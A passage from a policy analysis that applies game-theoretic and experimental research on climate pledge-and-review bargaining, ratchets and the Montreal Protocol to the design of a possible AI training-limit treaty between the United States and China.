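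These results depend on strong simplifications, including that the parties ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they could punish past behaviour and the delays were short, almost any outcome would be possible, including full cooperation. Harstad defends this simplification partly by arguing that countries often replace their chief climate negotiators, and the new ones may not know the history. The formula also gives only an upper limit on stable pledges. To make the parties settle at that limit, he has to add small random errors to the pledges.

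Harstad does not discuss AI, but his formula suggests looking at whether shocks to the American and Chinese governments' patience are related, and at which government is more patient. Some of the shocks would be unrelated, because American elections and Chinese domestic politics follow different calendars, but a serious AI accident or a sudden breakthrough would affect both governments at once. A government that expected to pull ahead during a delay would be more patient, and the other would have to offer it more.

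The theory also relies on the vote. In climate diplomacy, the closest thing to a vote is the decision to adopt or join a treaty. At Copenhagen in 2009, a few countries led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela prevented the conference from formally adopting the accord. But once the Paris Agreement was in force, no party could reject another's new NDC, so fear of rejection should do much less to raise later pledges. An AI treaty could preserve that fear by requiring every frontier state to accept each new set of pledges before it takes effect.

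### How shallow pledges attract members

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, puts the weight w into a model of a climate treaty. The states in this model cut emissions and invest in renewable energy over many years, but each member's gain from the treaty reduces to a short formula:

gain = α × (sum of the other members' pledges) − (β/2) × x² + γ.

The variable x is the depth of the state's own pledge, meaning the restraint beyond what the state would have done anyway. The value to a state of one unit of restraint by another is α. The burden of its own pledge depends on β and rises with the square of x, so doubling the pledge quadruples the burden. The value of future rounds is γ, which the current pledge does not affect.

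With n members, each one chooses x to maximise its own gain plus w times the gains of the n − 1 others. An extra unit of restraint gives the others α(n − 1) in total and costs the state βx. The state stops where w times the first equals the second, so its pledge is

x = w(n − 1)α/β.

Each member's gain is then proportional to (n − 1)² × w(1 − w/2). For a fixed number of members, both the pledge and the gain rise with w up to 1. Self-chosen pledges therefore leave each member worse off than a conventional bargain between the same states would.

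This agrees with what critics said before the Paris conference. The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called pledge-and-review "completely inadequate" in 2015, a line Harstad quotes at the top of his paper, and Tirole repeated the criticism two years later. Harstad accepts it for a fixed group of states, but replies that the group is not fixed because states can refuse to join.

A state that leaves the treaty saves the cost of its own pledge. However, each remaining member now has one fewer state to consider and reduces its pledge by wα/β. Measured in units of α²/β, the leaver saves w²(n − 1)²/2 and loses w(n − 1). Staying is at least as good as leaving if

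n ≤ 1 + 2/w,

so the stable number of members is 1 + 2/w, rounded down to a whole number.

In a treaty with four members, with pledges measured in units of α/β, each member pledges 3 if the weight w is 1, at a cost of 4.5. A member that leaves loses only 3 in benefits from the others, so one leaves and three remain. If w is 0.25, each member pledges 0.75, at a cost of about 0.28. A member that left would lose 0.75 in benefits, so all four stay, and more states join until there are nine. Shallow pledges attract members because cutting the weight to a quarter cuts the benefit of membership to a quarter but the cost to a sixteenth.

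| Weight w | States that matter | Members | Pledge of each | Total | Gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Many | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.25 | Many | 9 | 2 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

(The gains are in units of α²/β and leave out future rounds.)

With many potential members, each state pledges 2 whatever the weight w. A lower w makes each state care less about each partner, but it also has more partners. These two effects cancel exactly because costs rise with the square of the pledge. If costs rose more steeply, members of the larger group would each pledge less, although in Harstad's model they would still be better off.

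Harstad uses the model to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. The Paris membership of 195 implies a weight, w, of about 1/97. Setting w at 1 for Kyoto, he calculates that the committed countries should prefer pledge-and-review if there are 28 or fewer of them, and Kyoto's procedure if there are more. There were 37 in the 1990s, but seven countries later declined to take part in Kyoto's second period, while several developing countries became important enough to be worth recruiting.

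The explanation is plausible, but Paris is a weak test of it because Harstad infers the weight for Paris from the membership that the model is supposed to explain. The formula also implies that each of 195 states with a weight of 1/97 pledges as much as each of three states that count one another's interests fully, which seems optimistic. Harstad argues that empty pledges could explain the wide membership but not why governments changed the procedure. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the Paris pledges have any depth.

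### Two or three frontier states

Applying the model to AI goes beyond Harstad's own claims. Suppose that only three states can train the most dangerous models. Under a conventional bargain, with w at 1, all three are members and each pledges 2. Under pledge-and-review, with w at 0.25, the same three are members but each pledges 0.5. Pledge-and-review therefore reduces the treaty's depth by three quarters without adding any state that can train such models. The reduction is the same with two states.

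The answer can change with only a few relevant states. In a conventional treaty of three, each member gains 2. Under pledge-and-review with w at 0.25, each member would gain 1.97 in a treaty of four and 3.5 in a treaty of five. Members would therefore prefer pledge-and-review if at least five states joined, although their total restraint would exceed that of the original three only with six or more.

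The case for pledge-and-review is weakest now, while the United States and China are so far ahead. It will get stronger as more efficient training brings dangerous models within reach of other countries, and five or six states might matter to a treaty before long.

However, governments may be unable to choose the conventional bargain. Harstad compares two procedures that both produce an agreement, and does not consider a state that will sign only what it has written itself. President Trump's remarks at Shenzhen suggest that the United States may be such a state. If so, insisting on a conventional bargain would replace a pledge of 0.5 with no pledge.

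Harstad also considers treaties that take effect only when a minimum number of states have joined. If one departure would end the treaty, no member can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint, so members can make deeper commitments. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China to join would work this way. Neither country could stay out while the treaty restrained the other, but this would not induce a government that preferred no treaty at all to join.

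### Keeping shallow pledges

Besides attracting members, shallow pledges are easier to sustain. A state that breaks its pledge benefits from the others' restraint for a while, but they may abandon that restraint if they find out. Harstad calls an agreement self-enforcing if this threat is enough to make every member keep its pledge. He finds that it is self-enforcing only when w is below a certain limit, because deeper pledges require members to give up more. That limit does not depend on the number of members, since each new member increases the temptation to cheat and the loss from a breakdown in the same proportion.

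How low the limit is depends on whether the others notice a breach. Leave investment out of the model and treat each round as a single period. Let δ be the value a state places on next round's gains compared with this round's, and let φ be the chance that a breach comes to light and ends the agreement for good. States keep their pledges if

w ≤ 2δφ / (1 − δ + δφ).

When δ is 0.8, an agreement with a weight of 1 survives only if at least 25 per cent of breaches are detected, compared with about 4 per cent for an agreement with a weight of 0.25.

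I think this is a better argument for shallow AI pledges than the one about membership. Governments have little experience detecting secret training runs in a rival's data centres. Until they get better at it, they may be able to sustain only modest promises, even if a deeper agreement would benefit them all.

If an agreement is too deep to enforce itself, its members have to raise the cost of breaking it. In Harstad's account, this is why Kyoto's targets were legally binding and those of Paris are not. The 36 countries that remained in Kyoto's first period after Canada withdrew all met their targets. He also shows that a treaty with a known final round unravels, since nobody has a reason to keep a promise in that round or, by the same logic, in any earlier one. The members therefore have to expect new pledges after the current ones expire. (The best interval between pledges is the same in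 his model under either procedure.)

### Rivals with different stakes

The states in Harstad's main model differ only in energy demand and initial technology, and each gains equally from any other's restraint. AI adds military and commercial rivalry. A country that holds back its developers could lose a lead it considers vital, which makes restraint more burdensome and raises β. But a rival's restraint is also worth more to that country, which raises α. Since pledges depend on the ratio of the two, we cannot determine from the model alone whether rivalry makes pledges larger or smaller.

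The United States and China will find it harder to agree on a fair exchange if one of them is ahead. If the United States leads, an equal limit on the size of training runs may let China catch up, while a limit that preserves the American lead gives China less reason to sign. Harstad relaxes the assumption that states are identical mainly by letting some of them join whatever the terms. Even so, he finds that these committed states and the uncommitted ones can disagree about which procedure to use.

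The sum of pledges is also a poor measure of safety, because frontier AI is a weakest-link problem. Accepting weak pledges could therefore be worthwhile if it brought in the last missing frontier state, but would achieve little if it only brought in twenty states without frontier developers.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Harstad's model has no danger threshold, a point beyond which disaster strikes. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports that such a threshold can help cooperation a great deal if everyone knows where it is. In the paper's experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten and weren't told that the game was about climate change.

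Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding, and then made their real contributions. In other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both, after the players had contributed.

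Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster when the threshold and the loss were both known, and all ten did when only the loss was uncertain. None of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold avoided it. Groups contributed an average of 151 and 156 chips in the first two versions, but only 77 and 80 in the two with an uncertain threshold.

The players with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than those with a known threshold, about 16 chips each compared with 14 or 15. But most then contributed less than they had pledged, 82 per cent in one version and 75 per cent in the other. With a known threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

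The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is known to be 150, a player who holds back a few chips can cause the full €15 loss. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so everyone would be better off if all players bought expensive chips, even though no player gains from buying one.

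For AI, estimates of the danger point are much less precise than a range of 100 to 200. Experts disagree about whether a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, or even 10²⁹, would be catastrophically dangerous. The result therefore suggests that frontier states would make impressive pledges and then break them. Naming a threshold in the treaty, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, would not give states the incentive the students had. The students coordinated on 150 chips because they would lose €15 if they fell short, and a training run that crosses a treaty threshold triggers no comparable loss. Better tests of dangerous abilities might help by narrowing the range of estimates.

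The finding that an uncertain loss did no harm is only partly reassuring for AI. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was larger than the €6 a player had to spend on a fair share of the chips. Some governments doubt that advanced AI threatens a catastrophe at all, and the experiment did not include players who might lose nothing.

### A laboratory test of pledge bargaining

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining theory at the University of Auckland. Each player in a pair had 12 units of money and could contribute any even number of them to a common project, which returned 0.75 units to each player for every unit contributed. A selfish player contributes nothing and keeps all 12, but if both players contribute everything, each ends up with 18.

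In the basic version, contributions took effect immediately. In the other three versions they were pledges, and both players had to accept them. The main difference from Harstad's game is that after a rejection, the players received fixed amounts and did not bargain again. In one pledge version, each player's amount was always 12. In the other two, it was equally likely to be 6 or 18, and players learned both amounts before pledging in one version and only after pledging in the other. A player who would get 18 corresponds to an unexpectedly patient government in Harstad's theory. About 310 people took part, and each played 20 rounds with changing partners.

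| Version | Predicted average pledge | Actual average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 0 | – | – | 2.6 |
| Vote, 12 after a rejection | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Vote, 6 or 18, known before pledging | 2 to 5.5 | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Vote, 6 or 18, known only after pledging | 12 | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

Players pledged most when there was no uncertainty, although the theory predicted that uncertainty would produce the highest pledges. All three versions with a vote raised average earnings by about 10 per cent over the version without one, and did not differ significantly from one another. In the version with 12 after a rejection, contributions also held up for all 20 rounds, whereas in experiments of this kind they usually decline as selfish players discourage cooperative ones.

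Lippert and Tremewan think the vote helps because many people will contribute if their partner does. The vote lets them pledge generously without risk, since they can see their partner's offer and withdraw if it is too low. Uncertainty may have weakened the threat of rejection by making players too kind. Among players who could have had 18 while their partner got only 6, 19 per cent voted for an agreement against their own financial interest when the amounts came as a surprise, compared with 9 per cent when both players knew the amounts in advance.

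Governments are unlikely to be that kind to a rival, so Harstad's account of uncertainty may fit states better than it fit strangers in Auckland. The benefit of the vote is more relevant to AI, because two players resemble the United States and China more than they resemble 195 parties to a climate treaty. Two governments could also easily offer pledges that take effect only after each has seen the other's. The experiment doesn't show whether either would keep its pledge, because the experimenters carried out every accepted pledge automatically.

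### Negotiating one common commitment

States could negotiate a single number that applies to all of them instead of writing their own pledges. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating in an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. Most played in groups of four whose members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project.

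In the first version, each player chose an individual commitment, as in Paris. In the second, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them, much as negotiators attempted for Kyoto. In the third, each player proposed a single minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part. Players could stay out of the negotiation in every version.

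When the experimenters enforced the commitments, players contributed 83 per cent of the ideal amount if they negotiated a uniform minimum, 45 per cent if they made individual commitments, and 48 per cent if they negotiated separate amounts. Participation hardly differed, at 82, 83 and 88 per cent respectively. Contributions were low with separate amounts mainly because only 43 per cent of those negotiations ended in agreement.

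The uniform minimum works because a player who proposes a higher figure raises everyone's contribution if that proposal is the lowest, and owes only the lower amount if someone else proposes less. Players can therefore safely propose the amount they would like everyone to contribute. With an individual commitment, a generous player contributes more and gets nothing in return.

Without enforcement, contributions fell to 52 per cent of the ideal with a uniform minimum and to 34 per cent in the other two versions. In the version closest to pledge-and-review, where players made individual commitments, they promised 65 per cent of the ideal but delivered only 34. Enforcement added 31 percentage points to contributions under the uniform minimum but only 11 with individual commitments, so a treaty of self-chosen pledges may benefit relatively little from strict enforcement.

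*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) moved the comparison to a more realistic setting. Students at six universities in Germany and Switzerland represented ten parties, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, in day-long simulated climate conferences. At each university, one committee negotiated national emission cuts with a non-binding world goal, while the other negotiated a uniform carbon price that would bind every country that voted for it.

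The committees with a uniform price achieved substantially larger emission cuts for 2050. The other committees set equally ambitious world goals, but their national commitments did not add up to those goals. More countries also supported the uniform-price agreements, which surprised Hofmann and colleagues. Some had mixed motives, such as Russia and Saudi Arabia, which export fossil fuels and offered to join if the others kept the price low.

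The students started with a large advantage over real diplomats, because the organisers told the second committee that countries had already agreed to have a uniform price. Reaching that agreement may be the hardest part. The Munich experiment likewise imposed its rules from outside, and Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against assuming that a change of procedure would have the same effect in real negotiations. They also note that with 192 countries, the least willing one would reduce the common figure to almost nothing, so they suggest starting with a club of the main players.

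Frontier AI already has few main players. The closest equivalent of the uniform minimum would be a single ceiling on the size of training runs, set at the loosest level that any member proposes. No member would have to accept a tighter limit than its rivals. But a government that wanted to protect its lead could propose a ceiling far above any planned run, and that ceiling would apply to every member. Such a government might join for that purpose, as Russia and Saudi Arabia did in the simulation.

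Two governments might also manage to agree on separate ceilings. When Schmidt and Ockenfels repeated their experiment with four identical players, contributions were 58 per cent with separate amounts, 57 per cent with a uniform minimum and 41 per cent with individual commitments. Identical players could all see that equal shares were the obvious solution. The United States and China differ, but they could start from a figure that regulators already use, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and argue about how far each should depart from it.

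## How pledges are renewed and raised

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they knew that their first pledges would not meet its goal. They relied on a ratchet to close the gap, expecting each new nationally determined contribution (NDC) to be a "progression" beyond the last. An AI treaty that began with shallow pledges would need a similar ratchet, and three rounds of climate pledges give some idea of how well one works.

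### Three rounds of climate pledges

Governments have become less punctual in filing climate pledges. In 2015 the UN climate secretariat had pledges from 147 parties by 1 October, two months before the Paris conference, and most of the others soon followed. In the second round about 75 parties met the deadline at the end of 2020, and 28 of those were the European Union and its members, which file a single pledge. The United States and China did not file until 2021. In the third round, 95 per cent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). By that September, 64 parties had filed or announced a pledge, though 60 of them produced 63 per cent of the world's emissions. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints a summary from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), puts the share of countries with new pledges at about two thirds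 in October 2026.

Lateness would matter less if the pledges were strong. Climate Action Tracker's projections of warming by 2100 fell by about 1 °C in the five years after the Paris conference, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*, but stopped improving in about 2020.

The 2025 round changed very little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5 °C if every NDC was carried out, down from 2.6 to 2.8 °C a year earlier. But 0.1 °C of that improvement came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1 °C. A year later, UNEP's figure had risen back to 2.6 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, blamed the worse outlook on the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions (NDTV's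 *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026)).

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November during the UN climate conference COP31, also projects 2.6 °C of warming, unchanged from the year before. It concludes that the round did not meaningfully improve the outlook. The two assessments are not fully independent, because UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's data on the American withdrawal.

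| Assessment | Warming by 2100, current policies | Warming by 2100, pledges for 2030 and 2035 carried out |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C (before the new round) |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2025 | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7 °C | 2.6 °C |

Long-term pledges look better, but they have hardly changed either. In 2021, UNEP estimated that net-zero pledges could hold warming to 2.2 °C, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 2.1 °C.

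The emissions gap is UNEP's term for the difference between what the pledges would achieve and what the treaty's goal requires. To keep the overshoot of 1.5 °C as small as possible, emissions would have to fall from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. The pledges would cut them by 5–8 per cent by 2030 and 11–15 per cent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even if states also carried out the pledges that depend on foreign help, the gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year, compared with world emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

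The gap between pledges and actual policies also appeared to shrink in 2026, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the US withdrew, according to Mail & Guardian. A stocktake can therefore show states moving closer to their pledges because one of them has dropped its pledge. The withdrawal added only 0.06 to 0.07 °C to Climate Action Tracker's warming projection, because nearly 200 other countries also emit greenhouse gases. By contrast, little would remain of an AI treaty if one of only two frontier states left it.

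### Pledges and cheaper technology

The fall in projected warming after 2015 is the best evidence that the ratchet works, but some of it would have happened anyway. Since the Paris conference, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster (Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026)). Cheap solar panels reduce emissions in countries with weak pledges too. They also make it easy for governments to promise more, so a stronger NDC may result from cheaper technology rather than cause lower emissions.

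UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. Subsidies also helped make solar panels cheap. But a government can subsidise solar power without a treaty, so this is evidence for climate policy more than for renewed pledges. Growth in emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, which fits either explanation. None of these assessments estimates what would have happened with the same technology but no Paris Agreement.

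The 2025 round of pledges is a rough test of the ratchet. Clean sources met all of the growth in world electricity demand that year, so technology was still improving quickly, but the new pledges hardly lowered projected warming. If the ratchet itself did much to raise pledges, governments would probably have used this opportunity to promise a lot more.

For AI, technical progress mostly makes pledges harder to raise. Cheaper clean energy lets a state cut emissions at less cost, whereas more efficient training means a state gives up more by holding back, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. Progress in safety research is the closest equivalent to cheaper clean energy, but it would help only if developers could use it without losing much performance. An AI ratchet would therefore probably lack an advantage that the climate ratchet has had.

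### How long a pledge should last

Harstad's climate model gives one account of how long pledges should last. The states in the model invest in clean energy, which makes later emission cuts cheaper. A long pledge soon becomes outdated, because all the states would gain from more ambitious pledges once the new capacity exists but have to wait for the next round. A short pledge discourages investment, because a state's partners will expect a larger pledge in the next round if it has built many wind farms, so it enjoys the savings only until then. Economists call this a hold-up problem. For example, a wind farm that opens one year into a five-year pledge makes the pledge cheaper to keep for four years, but one that opens just before a new round saves the state almost nothing on its current pledge.

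The best length balances these two losses. It is the same under either bargaining procedure and for any number of members, and Harstad uses this to explain why the Kyoto and Paris treaties both settled on five years. The theory doesn't show that five years is better than three or eight.

Both losses would be different for AI. A pledge becomes outdated much faster, which favours short periods. If a state with better safeguards had to accept stricter duties at the next round, the hold-up problem would affect investment in safety research and monitoring equipment. Short periods could also encourage the wrong investment, because a state might rush to build data centres before each round to strengthen its bargaining position. But AI companies need less certainty than power companies. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the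 fastest planned gigawatt-scale one should take 12 months, so a company that knows the rules a year ahead can plan most of what it builds.

### The ratchet effect

A state that must exceed its previous pledge has a reason to start low. Many Soviet factory managers deliberately produced less than they could for a similar reason: they knew that a good year would bring a higher quota the next. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

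Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) tested this with 368 people in online sessions, reported in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW. Participants played five rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every player received 100 units of money (60 units were worth €1) and could give any amount to a common pool, which paid each member half a unit for every unit in it. A selfish player gives nothing and keeps 100, but if everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 200.

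The experiment had four versions. In two of them, a ratchet prevented players from giving less than they had in the previous round. Depending on the version, players either made one decision per round or spread the same 100 units over five smaller decisions, so they could react to the others during the round.

| Version | Average gift, first round | Average gift, last round | Average of all rounds |
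|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions, no ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

When players made one decision a round, the ratchet cut their first gifts by more than half. Their gifts then rose instead of falling, but only enough to make up for the cautious start, and average gifts with and without the ratchet did not differ significantly. Letting players decide more often nearly doubled the average gift, with or without the ratchet.

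The explanation begins with conditional cooperators, a common type of player who gives if others give. In games with one decision per round and no ratchet, players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next gift by 17.2 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Giving therefore declines, but disappointed players can protect themselves by stopping. The ratchet removes that protection, so players begin cautiously. Gallier and colleagues had simulated this before the experiment with artificial players, half of whom never gave anything. In the simulation, the ratchet left total giving unchanged if first gifts fell to 41 per cent of their usual size, close to the 45 per cent seen with real players.

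Small steps also protect players by limiting their early losses. Players gave an average of only 17.7 units in the first of the five decisions in a round, so those with selfish partners lost little before finding out. Players who saw others give then gave more.

This does not show that more deadlines alone would be enough. Players in the five-decision versions could not take back what they had already given in that round, so the successful design combined frequent decisions with a small ratchet. In climate diplomacy, governments meeting at Glasgow in 2021 asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2022, well ahead of the usual schedule. In the 2025 round, only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had updated those targets. Two earlier experiments also found that a ratchet may fail to raise contributions, though Gallier and Sturm worked on both.

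The equal averages also hide a difference in timing. When players made one decision a round, groups under the ratchet gave three times as much in the last round as groups without it. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so for the climate a late cut is worse than an early one of the same size. If AI systems get more dangerous each year, restraint in later years may matter more, and a treaty that starts gently and tightens would be less disappointing. Some of the difference is probably an artefact, because players knew which round was the last, and those without a ratchet had every reason to stop giving by then.

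Two frontier states could copy the small steps. Suppose each wants the other to lower its cap on training runs to a tenth of the present level. Each could make five successive cuts of 37 per cent, checking before each new cut that the other had made the last one. A government whose rival cheated at the first step would have given up 37 per cent of its cap instead of 90 per cent. The players in the laboratory could trust the figures on their screens, but governments would need equally good information about each other's data centres within weeks of each cut. Without it, frequent steps would only give them more occasions to suspect each other.

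### Five years at the pace of AI

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. Published estimates of the doubling time for this length include about four months and about seven months. The following figures are calculated from those two rates and are not a forecast.

| Time between pledges | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
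|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 years | about 33,000-fold | about 380-fold |

At the faster rate, if models could do one-hour tasks when a state wrote a five-year pledge, they could do tasks of about 33,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work, when the state renewed it. The trend could easily break down long before then. It also comes from years when no treaty limited training, and a treaty that worked would slow it. Danger also doesn't grow in proportion to the length of tasks. But even a much slower trend would leave a five-year pledge out of date for most of its term.

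The stocktake would have the same problem. The first climate stocktake was 14 months old when the new NDCs fell due. In 14 months, task length would grow 11-fold at the faster rate and 4-fold at the slower one. An AI stocktake would have to be finished within weeks, so a small technical staff would probably write it continuously and governments would read the latest version before they pledged.

A yearly pledge seems a reasonable compromise. A year is long enough for companies to plan data centres, and short enough that growth between pledges is at most 8-fold at these rates. That is still a lot, so states would probably need some way to act between pledges.

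### Dates and triggers

The parties could hold reviews on fixed dates or in response to events. Fixed dates are easy to verify and give officials time to prepare, but they also give developers time to act before the rules change. A company that expects a stricter cap in July can start its largest training run in June.

Setting a date for a review does not guarantee that the parties will reach a decision. COP31 ended in November 2026 without its main political agreement, after the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what future NDCs should contain, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), an advocacy group's account that blames the EU. A draft rule of procedure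 put that item on the agenda for the next session. The old NDCs remain in place in the meantime, which is tolerable for a problem that grows by less than 1 per cent a year.

A capability trigger would start a review when a model passed some test, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human help. The review would come when it was needed, whether after three months or three years. But someone has to run the test and report the result. A developer that dislikes reviews could test less thoroughly, and a government might withhold a result that revealed its own lead. The trigger would also have to apply to models still in training or in internal use, or the review would start after the most dangerous period had begun.

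An incident is harder to ignore than a test result, but it comes only after harm has occurred. The treaty would need a high bar for severity. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, about one a day, and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. It is often unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep limits in place could cause incidents on purpose. A state could also cause or exaggerate one to force a review of its rival's training.

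Scheduled reviews work better when combined with reviews triggered by events. The parties could meet every year, and any frontier state could call an early review after a specified test result or a serious incident. Calling a review should be easy because an unnecessary one does little harm. The treaty also has to specify what happens if a review ends in disagreement. If the existing caps simply stay in place, a state that wants looser limits can block tighter ones by prolonging the talks.

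### Which way an AI ratchet should turn

Pledges under the Paris Agreement are meant only to get stronger, because nobody expects emissions to become harmless. Limits on AI training, by contrast, are mainly meant to give people time to make powerful AI safe. If that succeeded, the limits would only hold back useful technology. One can therefore argue that an AI treaty should tighten as models become more capable, or that it should loosen as developers show that they can control their models.

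These two rules conflict less than they seem to. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a cap has to fall just to hold the permitted capability steady. If efficiency triples in a year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the parties want to let developers go somewhat further because safety has improved, they might cut it only to 5 × 10²⁵. The cap would then fall every year even while the treaty became more permissive, so it makes more sense to apply the ratchet to the risk the parties accept than to the number of operations.

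A promise to loosen limits might also weaken the ratchet effect, in which states make weak first pledges because they fear they can never relax them. A government that expected a strict cap to last forever would resist it or choose a very high cap instead. It would be less afraid to start with a strict cap if there were a believable rule for raising it.

Finke calls a rule that specifies what must be true before a treaty's limits can end a relaxation condition. He surveyed eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with such a rule, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to invent one. He judges possible conditions by four standards: whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when states have met them (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully (precedent).

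| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
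| A condition that the parties write later | – | – | High | Medium |

These are Finke's own judgements, and some are debatable. He gives the absence of incidents a high score for verifiability even though he admits that people may disagree about what caused an incident. He also concedes that having no incidents under strict limits is poor evidence about what would happen without those limits.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important standard, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases this order on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. By his reasoning, governments that are less afraid care more about the other three standards. A president who objects to any international control of AI would probably put sovereignty first, and would then prefer an easy exit to an accurate test of safety.

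Progress in preparedness is the only condition for relaxing the limits that scores high on accuracy, and even it is hard to get right. One version would rely on a council of experts, who might estimate the chance of catastrophe over 25 years with and without the limits. Governments could reasonably reject the council's answer if they worried about different risks, such as unemployment. Another version would require a capable model that testers cannot provoke into harmful answers. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a way to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days, so a treaty that had raised its cap after the first test would have had to lower it again within a week.

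States should raise their caps gradually and be able to lower them again, although lowering a cap cannot undo the training of a model that someone has already copied.

Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Diplomats would therefore not have to define safety before they understand it. The deadline is the weak point, because if an extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants the limits to end can refuse every proposal and wait. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen group of signatories might be enough, which would help unless the reluctant state belonged to the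 group. A safer default would continue the limits until the parties agreed on something better, but fewer states would sign such a treaty.

### Tightening without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster way to strengthen commitments. Parties review the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels on science, the environment and technology. To phase out a listed chemical sooner, they can adopt an adjustment at one of their meetings if the proposal has circulated for six months. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries present and voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notification and binds all parties, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

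The parties used this procedure early on. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had a later schedule. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment instead, which binds only the states that ratify it.

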